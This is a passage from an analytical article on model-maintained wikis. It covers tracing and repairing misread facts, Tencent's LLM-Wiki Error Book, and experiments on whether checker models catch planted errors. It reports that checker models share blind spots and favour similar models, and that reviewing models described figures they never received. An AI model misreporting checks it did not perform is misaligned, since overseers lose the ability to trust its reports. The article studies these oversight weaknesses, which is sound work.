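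Two people checked 120 review points from 30 randomly chosen papers, along with the 172 log entries those points cited. The log supported 98.3% of the points, but only 87.2% of the entries were faithful to the paper, and 84.2% of the points passed both tests. An auditor who checked the points only against the log would have missed 17 of the 19 faulty ones.

One main cause was reading a number from the wrong row or column of a table, and 60% of these misreadings involved tables with merged or multi-level headers. The other was adding an explanation that the paper never gave. Among the entries the model had updated, errors were concentrated in those it had revised repeatedly, which is a concern for wiki pages that change with every new source. The model was small, and a stronger one may misread less. The sample was also small, so the Wilson interval for the 87.2% runs from about 81% to 91%,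 and it should be wider because entries about the same paper are not independent.

### Answers that become sources

In Karpathy's design, saved answers go into the wiki, and the raw sources stay unchanged. *Circular Knowledge Corruption*, an unsigned note on the pattern, warns about a riskier variant in which saved answers go into the raw folder, where the model gives them the same authority as documents that a person selected. In the Alder example, an auditor could trace the claim to a file in the raw folder, find that the two match, and approve the claim. The note gives no measurements, but two experiments bear on how models treat their own output when they receive it as input.

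In *RAG Collapse* (2026), Druck and Smith ran 1,528 simulations in which a model answered questions from references that increasingly included articles based on its own answers. In 79.6% of them, the model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time. It also cited its own articles disproportionately often, even after controlling for quality. Druck and Smith, who work at the marketing firm Graphite Growth, left out questions with a single correct answer, so the study measures lost variety rather than false claims. Still, it suggests that a saved answer could influence later answers more than the pages it was based on.

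In *When Generated Information Returns*, Liu (2026) had four models write articles about 12 facts over five rounds, using a mixture of true and false accounts. From the third round on, the models also received either the previous round's articles or outside material. In the last round, 92 of 96 articles contained the complete false claim when the models received earlier articles, compared with 85 of 96 when they received outside material. But the models were also more cautious when they received earlier articles, explicitly endorsing the claim in 14 articles compared with 22.

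The result is weak evidence for models in general, because one model, Kimi, accounts for six of the seven extra articles. Three-quarters of the continuing outside accounts were also false, so the error was common either way. In a wiki, softer wording such as "reports put Alder's rate at 41%" still passes the number on to the next page, and a check that looks only for confident false statements may miss it.

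### Tracing the error

Suppose a colleague who knows Alder doubts the saved answer. An investigator can trace the error in seven steps, each relying on particular metadata.

1. **Find the claim.** The investigator notes the page, the exact sentence and the current commit before anyone edits them. This takes stable page names and a version history.
2. **Follow its citation to the summary.** The saved answer cites the comparison, which cites Alder's page, which cites the summary. Each claim needs its own citation, because a list of sources at the foot of a page doesn't show which one supplied the number.
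3. **Compare the summary with the raw source.** The summary must identify the file and the page or table within it. A checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents, shows whether this is still the file that the model read. Here the report says 14%, so the model misread it. If the report also said 41%, the investigator would need an independent source.
4. **Find the commit and the log entry.** A search of the summary's history for "41%" leads to the commit that introduced it, and the date leads to the log entry. This works best with one commit per source. If the log also records the model and the schema version, the investigator can check other sources that the same setup processed.
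5. **List every descendant page.** A descendant is any page that the model wrote using the wrong claim, directly or through another page. The investigator needs a record of what the model read when it wrote each page. Searching for "41%" finds the first three pages but misses the saved answer.
6. **Correct from the source outwards.** The summary comes first, then Alder's page, the comparison and the saved answer. The record of what the model read gives the order. Starting with the saved answer would risk rebuilding it from a comparison that still says 41%.
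7. **Record which gate passed the error, and why.** In this case the user had read the summary without opening the report, and lint had only compared pages. To establish this, the investigator needs a record of which checks ran on each commit, who or what ran them, and what they compared.

Karpathy's design supplies the version history, the log and the unchanged source. It doesn't require a record of what the model read, and ordinary wiki links are a poor substitute because they may only connect related topics. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026), a method for repairing agent memory, separates links that help with search from links that mean one item helped produce another, and uses only the second kind to decide what to repair. It then withdraws the affected items, rebuilds them, and puts them back after validation. *MemTX* (2026) describes a similar system and acknowledges that the system can't repair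 a derivation that nobody recorded.

In *What We Learned Running Our Own Operations on Agentic Memory*, Kromer reports that the consultancy Kromatic changed its records after its model invented a past engagement with the Austrian Federal Forestry Service, when the two had only exchanged ideas. Kromatic now stores each source as a separate object, so staff can find every page that cites an unreliable source. This would help less with Alder, whose annual report is correct. A list of pages citing the report would include pages that took other figures from it accurately, and would miss the saved answer, which cites only the comparison.

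If only the summary were corrected, the other pages would still mislead readers. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) simulated a supply-chain assistant that drew conclusions from facts, some of which were wrong. When they corrected a fact but left an outdated conclusion in memory, the assistant answered 90.7% of questions correctly. Removing the conclusion raised this to 99.6%. The later a correction came, the more conclusions the assistant had drawn from the error.

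Only about a quarter of the descendants in that simulation needed a new answer, because many conclusions, like the one about Birch, were the same before and after the correction. But these were yes-or-no conclusions, often supported by more than one fact. On chains of lookups where each step depended on the one before, little of the repair work could be avoided. A copied number is more like a step in one of these chains.

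Rebuilding a page can also go wrong. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MemShift*, separate noticing a change from repairing it. If a system misses a share m of the changed values, gets a share r of the rebuilt ones right, and a share a of the missed ones is right anyway, then

share correct after the change = (1 − m) × r + m × a

Detecting more changes therefore helps only if r is larger than a. In one test, users redefined terms such as "important contacts". A memory system that never detected the changes got 7.5% of the affected values right, while one that detected nearly every change and had a small model work out the new values got 6.7%. Programs that the model wrote to do the calculation performed far better. For the Alder pages, having code recompute the ranking and the ratio to Cedar would be safer than asking the model to revise the sentence.

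### Safeguards and their costs

*Circular Knowledge Corruption* proposes tagging text that a model wrote. A model wrote nearly every page of Karpathy's wiki, so the tag would have to separate summaries of raw files from answers built on other pages. *Training the Knowledge Base through Evidence Distillation and Write-Back Enrichment* (2026) describes a system that keeps model-written additions in a separate index, where operators can inspect them or roll them back. A business system in *From Prompts to Contracts* (2026) goes further and uses its wiki pages only as background, while claims with a source remain authoritative. Tags take almost no storage, but acting on them requires readers to return to the sources, and avoiding that work was much of the reason for building the wiki.

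The note also suggests counting how far each fact is from an outside source. One simple version would give the summary of Alder's report a count of 1, Alder's page 2, the comparison 3 and the saved answer 4. If every step corrupts a share e of the claims, and no later step repairs them, the share that is wrong after k steps is

1 − (1 − e)ᵏ

If e is 2%, the chance of an error is 2% after one step and 7.8% after four. The count requires the same record of what the model read as the trace does, plus a rule for claims with several inputs. Auditors can use the count to choose risky pages to check, but it can't detect an error. The 41% was already wrong at a count of 1, so an audit limited to high counts would never reach the summary.

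Rebuilding the wiki from raw sources alone removes saved answers and any damage from repeated editing, but the model may misread the sources again. Suppose the wiki has 1,000 claims and the model misreads 1% of them each time. The old wiki has ten errors and the new one has about ten different ones, so replacing the old wiki doesn't reduce the number of misreadings. Comparing the two is more useful because it would show about 20 disagreements, which a person could settle by opening the sources. However, the comparison would miss an error if a confusing table misled the model the same way both times, and matching claims across two differently worded wikis takes work.

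A full rebuild also takes a lot of processing. At Karpathy's estimate of 10 to 15 pages per source, rebuilding from 100 sources means 1,000 to 1,500 page updates. Chu (2026), in *When Evidence Changes*, measured the alternatives on hospital records, using two small models. After a document changed, repairing only the affected notes took a fifth to a tenth as many tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure text) as rebuilding all of them. But on short records, every system with stored notes used at least twice as many tokens overall as rereading the records for each question. With records of about 10,000 tokens, stored notes took fewer total tokens than rereading everything after 2 to 14 uses, although rereading only the relevant documents took fewer still. For one misread number, a targeted repair is the better choice. A full rebuild makes more sense when nobody recorded which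 pages depend on which.

Human approval of every change takes the most time. If five sources a day each change 12 pages, and each page takes two minutes to review, the reviewer spends two hours a day and would still approve the 41% unless they opened Alder's report. Checking only the five summaries, at ten minutes each with the source open, would take 50 minutes and could stop this error before it spread. It would miss mistakes the model made later when updating other pages. Kromatic asks a person to decide only ambiguous cases, but a clearly written wrong number may not look ambiguous. Tencent's wiki, described by Ming and colleagues, automates much of this work with checks at entry and periodic repairs.

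### Human control as the wiki grows

Critics of the design doubt that people will keep up with the checking. Gohr, in *Thoughts on "LLM Wikis"*, a newsletter for users of the wiki software DokuWiki, argues that Karpathy's version works because he supervises it closely. Gohr expects that an unsupervised version would become a mass of files that the model can search but people can't easily navigate or trust. Gohr also objects that the design has no owners, permissions or approvals, which a company would need. Some of this can be fixed, since Karpathy leaves the folder structure open and Git can record who made each change. The limit on people's time is harder to fix. Someone who checks 200 claims a month needs 50 months to check a wiki of 10,000 claims, and 100 months if it doubles in size.

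Karpathy argues that people abandon wikis because the upkeep grows faster than the value, and that a model doesn't get bored and brings the effort of maintenance close to zero. The journalist Casey Newton's *An LLM wiki changed how I work* supports the first claim. Newton used to keep topic pages by hand but fell behind as their number grew. By August 2026, a model was maintaining more than 1,440 pages that Newton used daily. Yet after about a month, the wiki still needed "more or less constant maintenance" because pages grew too long and scripts broke. The R&D World writer had reviewed about 430 of some 760 pages well enough to publish them, and found that the time spent and the time saved were roughly equal after one month.

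Neither side gives an error rate, so we can't tell from these accounts whether a model-maintained wiki is more accurate than a neglected human one. Newton opens the original sources before repeating a claim in an article or podcast. The work depends on how many claims Newton uses, not how many the wiki holds, so it stays manageable as the wiki grows. This protects the published work, but the wiki improves only if someone also corrects the page and any pages derived from it.

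## Tencent's LLM-Wiki: automatic checks at entry and periodic repair

Newton and the R&D World writer both found that a model-maintained wiki still needed a lot of human work. Ming and colleagues, who work on Tencent's messaging service WeChat, tried to automate that work with code and models. In May 2026, they described LLM-Wiki, a system that follows Karpathy's idea of compiling documents into linked pages. It adds automatic checks on every update and an Error Book, a file of detected errors and the rules the system derives from them. The design includes no human review of pages.

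The wiki's main readers are AI agents that search it and follow its links to answer questions. One of the team's wikis, built from 3,440 short passages, has 5,825 pages on people, places, films and other subjects. Each page has a one-line summary, a list of key facts, links to related pages, and references to sources. A separate folder holds the original articles and a digest of each passage.

### From passage to page

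Documents arrive in batches. According to the paper's pseudo-code, the system takes each passage in a batch through seven steps.

1. It looks through the wiki's directory indexes and selects up to five existing pages that the passage might affect.
2. The model receives the passage, the selected pages and the current rules, and writes a proposed update. This can include new pages, changes to old ones, links and index entries.
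3. Code checks the structure of the update. It looks for links to pages that don't exist, missing sections, badly formatted source references, mismatches between the indexes and the files, and changes to pages that the model had not been given.
4. A model checks the content. It looks for facts that the cited source doesn't support and for contradictions between related pages.
5. If either check finds an error, the system adds it to the Error Book and refreshes the list of rules.
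6. Code repairs the structural errors in the proposed update.
7. The system applies the update to the wiki.

After the last passage, the system checks whether a periodic repair is due. If it is, a model corrects the errors listed in the Error Book. The system then checks the corrected pages again and closes the entries for errors that no longer appear.

In the pseudo-code, the repair function in step 6 receives only structural errors. The structural check works much like a review gate, except that it repairs bad updates instead of rejecting them. The content check only records errors in the Error Book before step 7, which runs unconditionally, so an update with a known unsupported fact still enters the wiki.

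The paper's prose differs slightly from its pseudo-code. In the prose, code repair runs after every batch, so broken links would also stay in the wiki briefly. Missing pages wait for the periodic repair, presumably because code can't write them. In both versions, unsupported facts and contradictions wait for the periodic repair.

The five-page limit means that one misread passage can directly change at most five existing pages, compared with the 10 to 15 that Karpathy expects a source to touch. However, the selection may miss a page that contradicts the new text, and then the model will not receive it. The later check for contradictions only samples the wiki. Its 5,825 pages form about 17 million pairs, so comparing them all would be impractical.

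### Two errors in the Error Book

Each entry in the Error Book records what went wrong, the root cause, a rule, a verification method, and whether the entry is open or closed. The paper divides an entry's life into five stages: discover, attribute, constrain, inject, and verify and close.

The errors in this example are invented, but the page and the rules come from the paper. The page is about John V, a sixteenth-century German prince who ruled Anhalt-Dessau and later Anhalt-Zerbst. Suppose the model links his wife's name to a page that doesn't exist and writes that he ruled all of Anhalt.

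| Stage | Broken link | Unsupported fact |
|---|---|---|
| Discover | Code finds no file at the link's address | A model finds that the cited digest mentions only the two principalities |
| Attribute | The writer assumed that the page existed and didn't check the index | The writer over-generalized from the passage |
| Constrain | Never link to a page that is not in the index | Do not add attributes that the cited digest doesn't support |
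| Inject | The rule joins the writing prompt for later passages | The rule joins the writing prompt for later passages |
| Verify and close | Code checks the page again and finds no broken link | A model checks the page again and finds support for every fact |

Repair runs alongside these stages. Code removes the link before the update reaches the wiki, but the claim about Anhalt enters the wiki and stays there until a periodic repair corrects it.

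Turning an error into a rule is the most distinctive part of the design. NELL's team corrected bad beliefs one at a time, whereas one rule about links could prevent thousands of broken links. This approach works best when the rule is easy to follow and check, like the one about links. "Do not add unsupported attributes" is much harder to apply, because a model usually has no signal that it is over-generalizing.

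A rule can also be too broad. *M2Note* (2026) describes a similar notebook of mistakes for models that work with images, and requires each new rule to include one or two situations where it should not apply. *AgentBrew* (2026) uses a strong model to turn a weaker model's failures into rules, tests each rule in the task environment before storing it, and merges near-duplicates. Ming and colleagues describe no such test. A wiki also has nothing like a task environment to show immediately whether a sentence is right.

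The number of rules also matters, because the system adds every open rule to the writing prompt. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules that a program could check. By 80 rules, almost every answer broke at least one. This is partly arithmetic, since a model that follows each rule 97% of the time, independently of the others, would follow all 80 in only about 9% of its answers. Breaking one rule in 80 may do little harm to a wiki, so how often the model breaks each rule is a more useful measure. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites an earlier study of 20 models in which the strongest followed their instructions steadily up to a certain number and then got sharply worse. Ming and colleagues don't report how many rules were open at once.

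Closing entries keeps the prompt short, but the model may then start making the same mistakes again, because the system appends only open rules and a closed entry's rule apparently leaves the prompt. The test for closing an entry is also weak evidence that the rule works, because it re-checks pages that once had the error, and in the pseudo-code it does so immediately after a model has repaired them. The page on John V, for example, would pass because of the repair. To find out whether the rule prevents new errors, the team would have to compare how often they appear on new pages with and without the rule.

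### How long a flagged fact stays

The system re-validates pages every 10 batches. The paper's prose says the model repair runs every N articles but doesn't give N. The pseudo-code runs re-validation and repair together, so it is reasonable to take 10 batches as the interval for both.

The formula for dwell time then applies. Suppose each repair succeeds on 80% of the flagged facts still in the wiki. The mean dwell time for a flagged fact is

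10 × (1/0.8 − 1/2) = 7.5 batches

For a wiki that receives one batch a week, this is seven and a half weeks. In that time, agents can read the claim, and the model can use the page as input when it writes other pages, with no warning that the claim is doubtful. The new rule in the writing prompt is general and doesn't identify the claim, and the page format has no field for marking doubtful claims.

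Unsupported facts that the content check misses are a bigger problem. They have no entry in the Error Book, and re-validation covers only pages that had a detected error. Suppose five unsupported facts enter with each batch and the check flags three of them. The number of flagged facts awaiting repair levels off at about 3 × 7.5 = 22.5, while the two missed facts per batch accumulate to 200 after 100 batches. Repairing twice as often would halve the 22.5 but would not reduce the 200. The sampled check for contradictions might find some of the missed facts, but only if another page has the correct version.

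The system could instead hold back every update with a flagged fact, but this would also block correct facts that the checker had flagged by mistake. If a third of the flags were false alarms, the system would block one correct statement for every two unsupported ones. The real rate probably depends on the checker and on what it reads. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, compared five methods of training models to be more factual and found that the choices of judge model and evidence source each changed the scores more than any of the methods did. False alarms are a problem for the existing design too, because the periodic repair may delete or weaken a correct statement. Publishing flagged facts with a visible mark would avoid blocking correct ones and still show agents which facts were flagged, but agents would need instructions on how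 to treat the mark.

### What the check compares, and which model runs it

The paper defines an unsupported fact as a claim with no basis in the cited source digest. A page that repeats an error from its digest, such as the 41% in the Alder example, would therefore pass the check. The pseudo-code gives the content check access to the source archives, which include the full articles, so the checker may be able to look beyond the digest, but the paper doesn't state that it does. Digests can be faulty, since the periodic repair includes completing incomplete ones.

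The seven error types in the Error Book don't include stale facts, which Ming and colleagues leave to future work, or omissions. The code detects when a required section is missing, but neither check looks for facts that the model left out. LLM-Wiki scored 2.3 points below another system, HippoRAG 2, on questions that needed only one document, and Ming and colleagues attribute this partly to pages that omit fine details. *Streaming Knowledge Compilation* describes WiCER, a method that looks for such gaps by testing the wiki with questions. When an answer is missing, WiCER marks the fact as one to keep and compiles the wiki again. It finds only the gaps that its questions cover.

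Ming and colleagues used GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, for all wiki compilation. The content check is a step in the compilation algorithm, and the paper names no other model for it. The same model therefore almost certainly wrote, checked and repaired the pages, though the paper doesn't say so outright. The paper also doesn't test the checker with known errors. The planted-error experiments below address whether a model can catch its own kind of mistake.

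GLM-5.1 also answered the questions in the main tests. When the team repeated the tests with GPT-4o answering from the same pages, the wiki still beat ordinary retrieval by 5.1 to 16.9 points. This shows that the pages are useful to a different model, but both models read the same facts, including any errors.

### Which errors the system found

The team reports each type's share of the detected errors. Three of the wikis came from public question-answering sets, and the fourth, AuthTrace, came from 860 works by five Chinese prose writers.

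| Type of error | Found by | Three question-answering wikis | AuthTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken links | Code | 55.8–63.8% | 29.1% |
| Malformed source references | Code | 18.9–22.3% | 28.5% |
| Index mismatches | Code | 2.2–8.2% | 10.9% |
| Incomplete pages | Code | 2.1–2.3% | 9.1% |
| Changes to unselected pages | Code | 2.6–3.6% | 2.4% |
| Unsupported facts | Model | 5.8–7.2% | 12.7% |
| Contradictions between pages | Model | 1.9–3.1% | 7.3% |

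The table may understate the share of wrong facts because it covers only detected errors. At least 80% of those were structural in every wiki, but code can find practically every broken link, while a model may miss many unsupported facts. In the HotpotQA wiki, unsupported facts made up 5.8% of detected errors. If the model caught only one in five, there were 29 unsupported facts for every 94 errors of other types, or about 24% of the total. False alarms would lower this share.

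The paper also doesn't report the total number of errors, so readers can't convert the shares into errors per page, and the same table could describe a wiki with few errors or many.

### What the question-answering tests measured

To measure the effect of the Error Book, Ming and colleagues switched it off and compared the answers on the three public sets, using 500 questions from each. They scored answers with F1, which combines precision, the share of words in the answer that also appear in the reference answer, with recall, the share of words in the reference that appear in the answer:

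F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Question set | With the Error Book | Without it | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.839 | 0.801 | 3.8 |
| MuSiQue | 0.739 | 0.699 | 4.0 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.911 | 0.877 | 3.4 |

Without the Error Book, LLM-Wiki would have scored below the retrieval system LightRAG on HotpotQA, but other parts of the design contributed more. Preventing the agent from searching again and following links lowered scores by 11.7 to 13.8 points, and replacing the pages with plain passages lowered them by 6.1 to 7.0.

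The paper gives no margin of error for these losses. With 500 questions, a single score of 71% for exactly correct answers has a margin of about 4 points. Comparing two systems on the same questions is more precise, and a loss on all three sets is unlikely to be due to chance.

The cause of the loss is less clear, because the test removed the rules and the repairs together. Broken links were by far the most common error, and they directly impair an agent that answers by following links. Better links could account for most of the gain, with little or no improvement in the facts. The test would have been more informative on AuthTrace, where 20% of detected errors concerned content, but the team ran it only on the other three.

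F1 is also a poor measure of whether the pages are accurate. One of the questions asks when John V's father died, and the answer is 12 June 1516. If a page gave the year as 1561 and the agent repeated it, two of the three words would still match, for an F1 of 0.67. An agent can also answer correctly when the page is wrong, because it may already know the answer. With no documents, GLM-5.1 scored between 0.456 and 0.638 on the three sets.

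Most of the wiki also could not have affected the score, because the agent never read it. The agent read between 2.5 and 3.9 pages per question on average, so 500 questions involved at most about 1,950 page reads, some of them repeats. At least two-thirds of the 5,825 pages in the 2WikiMultiHopQA wiki went unread. The tests also did not measure the harm from flagged facts that stay live between repairs. The team finished compiling each wiki, including three extra rounds of code and model repair at the end, before asking any questions. People who use a wiki while it is still growing read it without that final clean-up.

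Three of the authors audited the automatic judge, GPT-4o-mini, by scoring 240 answers to AuthTrace questions without knowing which system had produced them or how the judge had scored them. They agreed with the judge 89.6% of the time and were slightly stricter. This is good evidence that the judge could score answers, but nobody compared the wiki's pages with their sources.

Such a comparison would have been feasible, since a random sample of a few hundred claims would have given a usable estimate. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) reports a much larger check, covering 20,092 claims about 2,010 subjects in an encyclopedia that models wrote from memory. The share of claims confirmed as true fell from 94% to 56% as the subjects became more obscure, but the share found false stayed below 2%. The rest could not be verified. An "unsupported" flag in an Error Book may likewise mark a true statement that the source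 does not mention.

The Tencent team has come closest to measuring faithfulness in a follow-up paper, *WikiLoop* (Ming, Li and Que, 2026). They trained a model to edit this kind of wiki by rewarding edits that led to better answers, and tested each edit on a copy of the wiki with questions that the edit should help answer. Unfaithful entries fell from 10.6% to 7.2% of edit-question pairs, and gaps in the evidence fell from 28.9% to 17.6%. These are percentages of pairs, so they are not error rates for the wiki. The paper also doesn't explain how the team judged faithfulness.

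The reward didn't include faithfulness, but a separate check for source support screened the example edits the model first learned from, which may explain part of the improvement. Even so, training for better answers removed about 40% of the evidence gaps but only a third of the unfaithful entries. The team discarded every edit after scoring it, so the experiment can't show whether the remaining errors would build up over hundreds of updates.

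## Planted-error experiments: what a second model catches

Tencent's system relies on a model to notice unsupported facts, but Ming and colleagues did not test that model on known errors. One way to do so is error seeding, in which a tester takes text they believe is correct, changes some statements, keeps a list of the changes, and asks a reviewer to find the mistakes. The share of planted errors that the reviewer finds estimates its catch rate. If it finds 70 out of 100, the Wilson interval runs from 60% to 78%. The tester should also include some unaltered text, because a reviewer that objected to every sentence would find every planted error.

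The result depends on which errors the tester plants. Litvak (2026) planted errors in psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* and had to start again because the first set was too easy to show differences between the models. Xi, Rao and Payan (2025) used models to insert errors into scientific papers for the 713 test cases in *FLAWS*, and had to avoid edits that revealed the error. Planted errors may also differ from the ones a model makes when it writes. Someone testing a wiki's checker could reuse real errors from past audits and plant them in a copy of the pages, so that nobody reads them as fact.

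### A test with 145 planted errors

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, used two models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, to review papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. Both models were well behind the frontier by then. Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 papers and left the evidence against each one in place. For example, a speed-up might be 2.5-fold in the abstract but still 2.25-fold in the results section. The reviewer needed no outside knowledge and only had to compare two parts of the paper, much as a checker compares a wiki page with its source.

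The errors fell into three categories: numbers and claims that contradicted the results, reversed conclusions or trends, and descriptions that contradicted a figure. Pixtral-Large also judged the reviews, and counted an error as found only if the review identified both where it was and what was wrong. Alharbi rechecked 63 of these judgements and agreed with 92.1% of them.

When the prompt simply asked for a review, the two models caught 12.1% of the errors on average. The table gives the rates for reviews based on text alone.

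| Planted error | Qwen2.5-VL | Pixtral-Large |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid statistical claim, such as calling p = 0.08 significant | 28% | 67% |
| Number that contradicts the results | 1% | 36% |
| Reversed trend, such as "degrades" for "improves" | 0% | 0% |
| All 145 errors | 11% | 18% |
| All 145 errors, with an instruction to cross-check | 22% | 25% |

The invalid statistical claims were the easiest to catch, probably because a reader can spot many of them without looking elsewhere in the paper. Neither model caught any reversed trends, which still read naturally. Telling the models to compare the abstract with the results and the text with the figures raised the overall detection rate to only 22.2%.

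The models detected fewer of the planted errors when they received the figures along with the text. When they received no figures, half of their reviews described figures anyway. A checker's statement that it has compared a page with its source is therefore weak evidence that it did.

Alharbi analysed the models' scores only for unaltered papers, so the study doesn't show whether a planted error lowers a score. The scores hardly varied with quality anyway. Human reviewers gave the clearly rejected papers an average of 3.4 out of 10 and the clearly accepted ones 6.8. Both models, when given only the text, gave every group an average between 7.0 and 7.2. With figures, the averages rose to as much as 8.1. An operator who approved pages based on a model's overall quality score would have had almost no protection.

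### What newer models find

Newer models do much better. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning papers. The table gives the astrophysics results with detailed instructions. Claude Code is an agent that runs Claude Opus 4.7 and can execute code and download papers. Skepthical is the team's own system, which combines several models, checks calculations with code, and always opens the cited papers.

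| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 58% | 45% | 36% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21% | 79% | 55% | 58% | 53% |
| GPT-5.5 | 18% | 80% | 76% | 73% | 61% |
| Claude Code | 27% | 91% | 71% | 56% | 61% |
| Skepthical | 47% | 80% | 74% | 82% | 71% |

In a citation error, the paper misreports one of its sources, for example by giving a wrong value or reversing a conclusion. These errors matter most for a knowledge base because they are the closest equivalent to a wiki page that misreports a document. Every reviewer caught fewer of them than of any other type, so an operator who tested a checker only on arithmetic would greatly overestimate how well it catches misread sources.

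Omissions are also hard to catch. Litvak's final set had 100 errors in ten papers, some made by deleting text. GPT-5.5 caught the most, with 71, and the weakest of the 11 systems caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged the omission. A qualification lost from a wiki is the same kind of error, though a checker with the source could find the missing words there.

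### Shared blind spots

If the 11 systems had missed errors independently, the chance of all of them missing a given error would have been about 1 in 6,500. Instead, all 11 missed the same seven errors out of 100. Some errors are harder to catch than others, and models also tend to make the same mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second collection of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

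A checking model that makes the same factual error as the writing model will approve that error. When Kim and colleagues graded other models against one model's answers, the grades were too high for models less accurate than that one, especially those from the same company.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance, so raw agreement makes good models look more alike than they are. Their measure is

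similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The similarity measure is 0 for models that agree only as often as chance predicts from their accuracy, and 1 for models that always agree. Nine models then judged other models' answers without an answer key, and all nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rated its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B as 67% correct. But on the multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

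The cost of shared mistakes can be calculated from the correlation ρ between two checkers' misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if both checkers miss exactly the same errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula. If the checkers miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the wrong claims, then

share missed by both = m₁ × m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

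If two checkers each miss 30% of errors and their misses are independent, they both miss 9% of errors. A correlation of 0.5 between their misses adds 10.5 percentage points (0.5 × 21%), so they both miss 19.5%.

| Correlation | Missed by both | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 14.3% | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 35% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% |

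When both checkers have the same catch rate c, the last column equals c × (1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.5 halves the value of the second checker.

Correlations of this size are realistic. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a mix of fairly easy benchmarks, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.53 for models from the same developer and 0.46 for models from different developers. On a harder benchmark, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. These were errors in answering questions, so the correlation could be different when models check a page against its source.

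Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used a task much closer to checking. Nine models from seven families read two short texts and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The design effect from cluster sampling applies here too, with judges in place of claims on a page:

effective number of judges = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

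When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when they all agreed. Kohli defined the right answer as the majority view of 100 people, so some of the errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. Even so, a unanimous panel of models is much weaker evidence than the same number of independent judges agreeing would be.

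*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had models check whether agents' work met a list of requirements. The errors of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro overlapped by 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. This low overlap is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the models err independently. Two checkers that each err on a random 10% of items would share only about 5% of their combined errors.

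### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Two reviewers' results can also be used to estimate how many errors remain, without planting any. Suppose one reviewer finds 30 errors, the other finds 24, and 18 of these are the same. The second reviewer found 18 of the first one's 30, or 60%. If it catches 60% of all errors, its 24 finds imply a total of 40:

estimated total = 30 × 24 / 18 = 40

Together the reviewers found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different errors, leaving an estimated four unfound. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. Before counting errors, someone has to remove the false alarms and decide which findings refer to the same error.

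The method assumes that the reviewers' misses are independent. If both tend to find the easy errors, their overlap is too large and the estimate is too low. If each specializes in a different kind of error, the estimate can be too high. The estimate also leaves out errors that neither reviewer can detect, such as faithful copies of a bad source. If there were ten of those in the example, the true total would be 50, with 14 still to find.

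*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) provides counts that can test the method. Song planted 150 errors in 30 Korean-language pieces (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. In one pair of reviews, Claude found 56 of the errors in a new session and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. The method therefore gives an estimated total of 56 × 64 / 35, or about 102 errors. The two reviews found 85 different errors, so the estimate implies that about 17 remained, when the actual number was 65.

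These counts imply a correlation of only about 0.31. GPT-5.4 caught 43% of all the errors but only 31% of those Claude missed. Song matched findings to errors automatically and didn't check the matches by hand, so the individual counts are uncertain.

High catch rates don't fix the problem. If a store has 100 errors and two checkers each catch 70, with a correlation of 0.5 between their catches, the expected overlap is 59.5 errors. The estimated total is then about 82, of which the checkers have found 80.5. The operator would conclude that about two errors remained, when the actual number was 19.5. It is safer to treat the estimate as a rough minimum than as evidence that the store is nearly clean.

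Gorbett and colleagues suggest a different test for shared errors, one that doesn't assume the models' errors are independent. Both models judge a claim and its opposite in separate prompts, such as "Alder lost a larger share of its customers than Cedar" and "Alder lost a smaller share of its customers than Cedar". Unless the two shares are equal, exactly one statement is true, so if both models accept both statements, they share an error. With a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, the test exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted, depending on the dataset. It cannot detect an error when both models consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one.

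### Using disagreement to order human work

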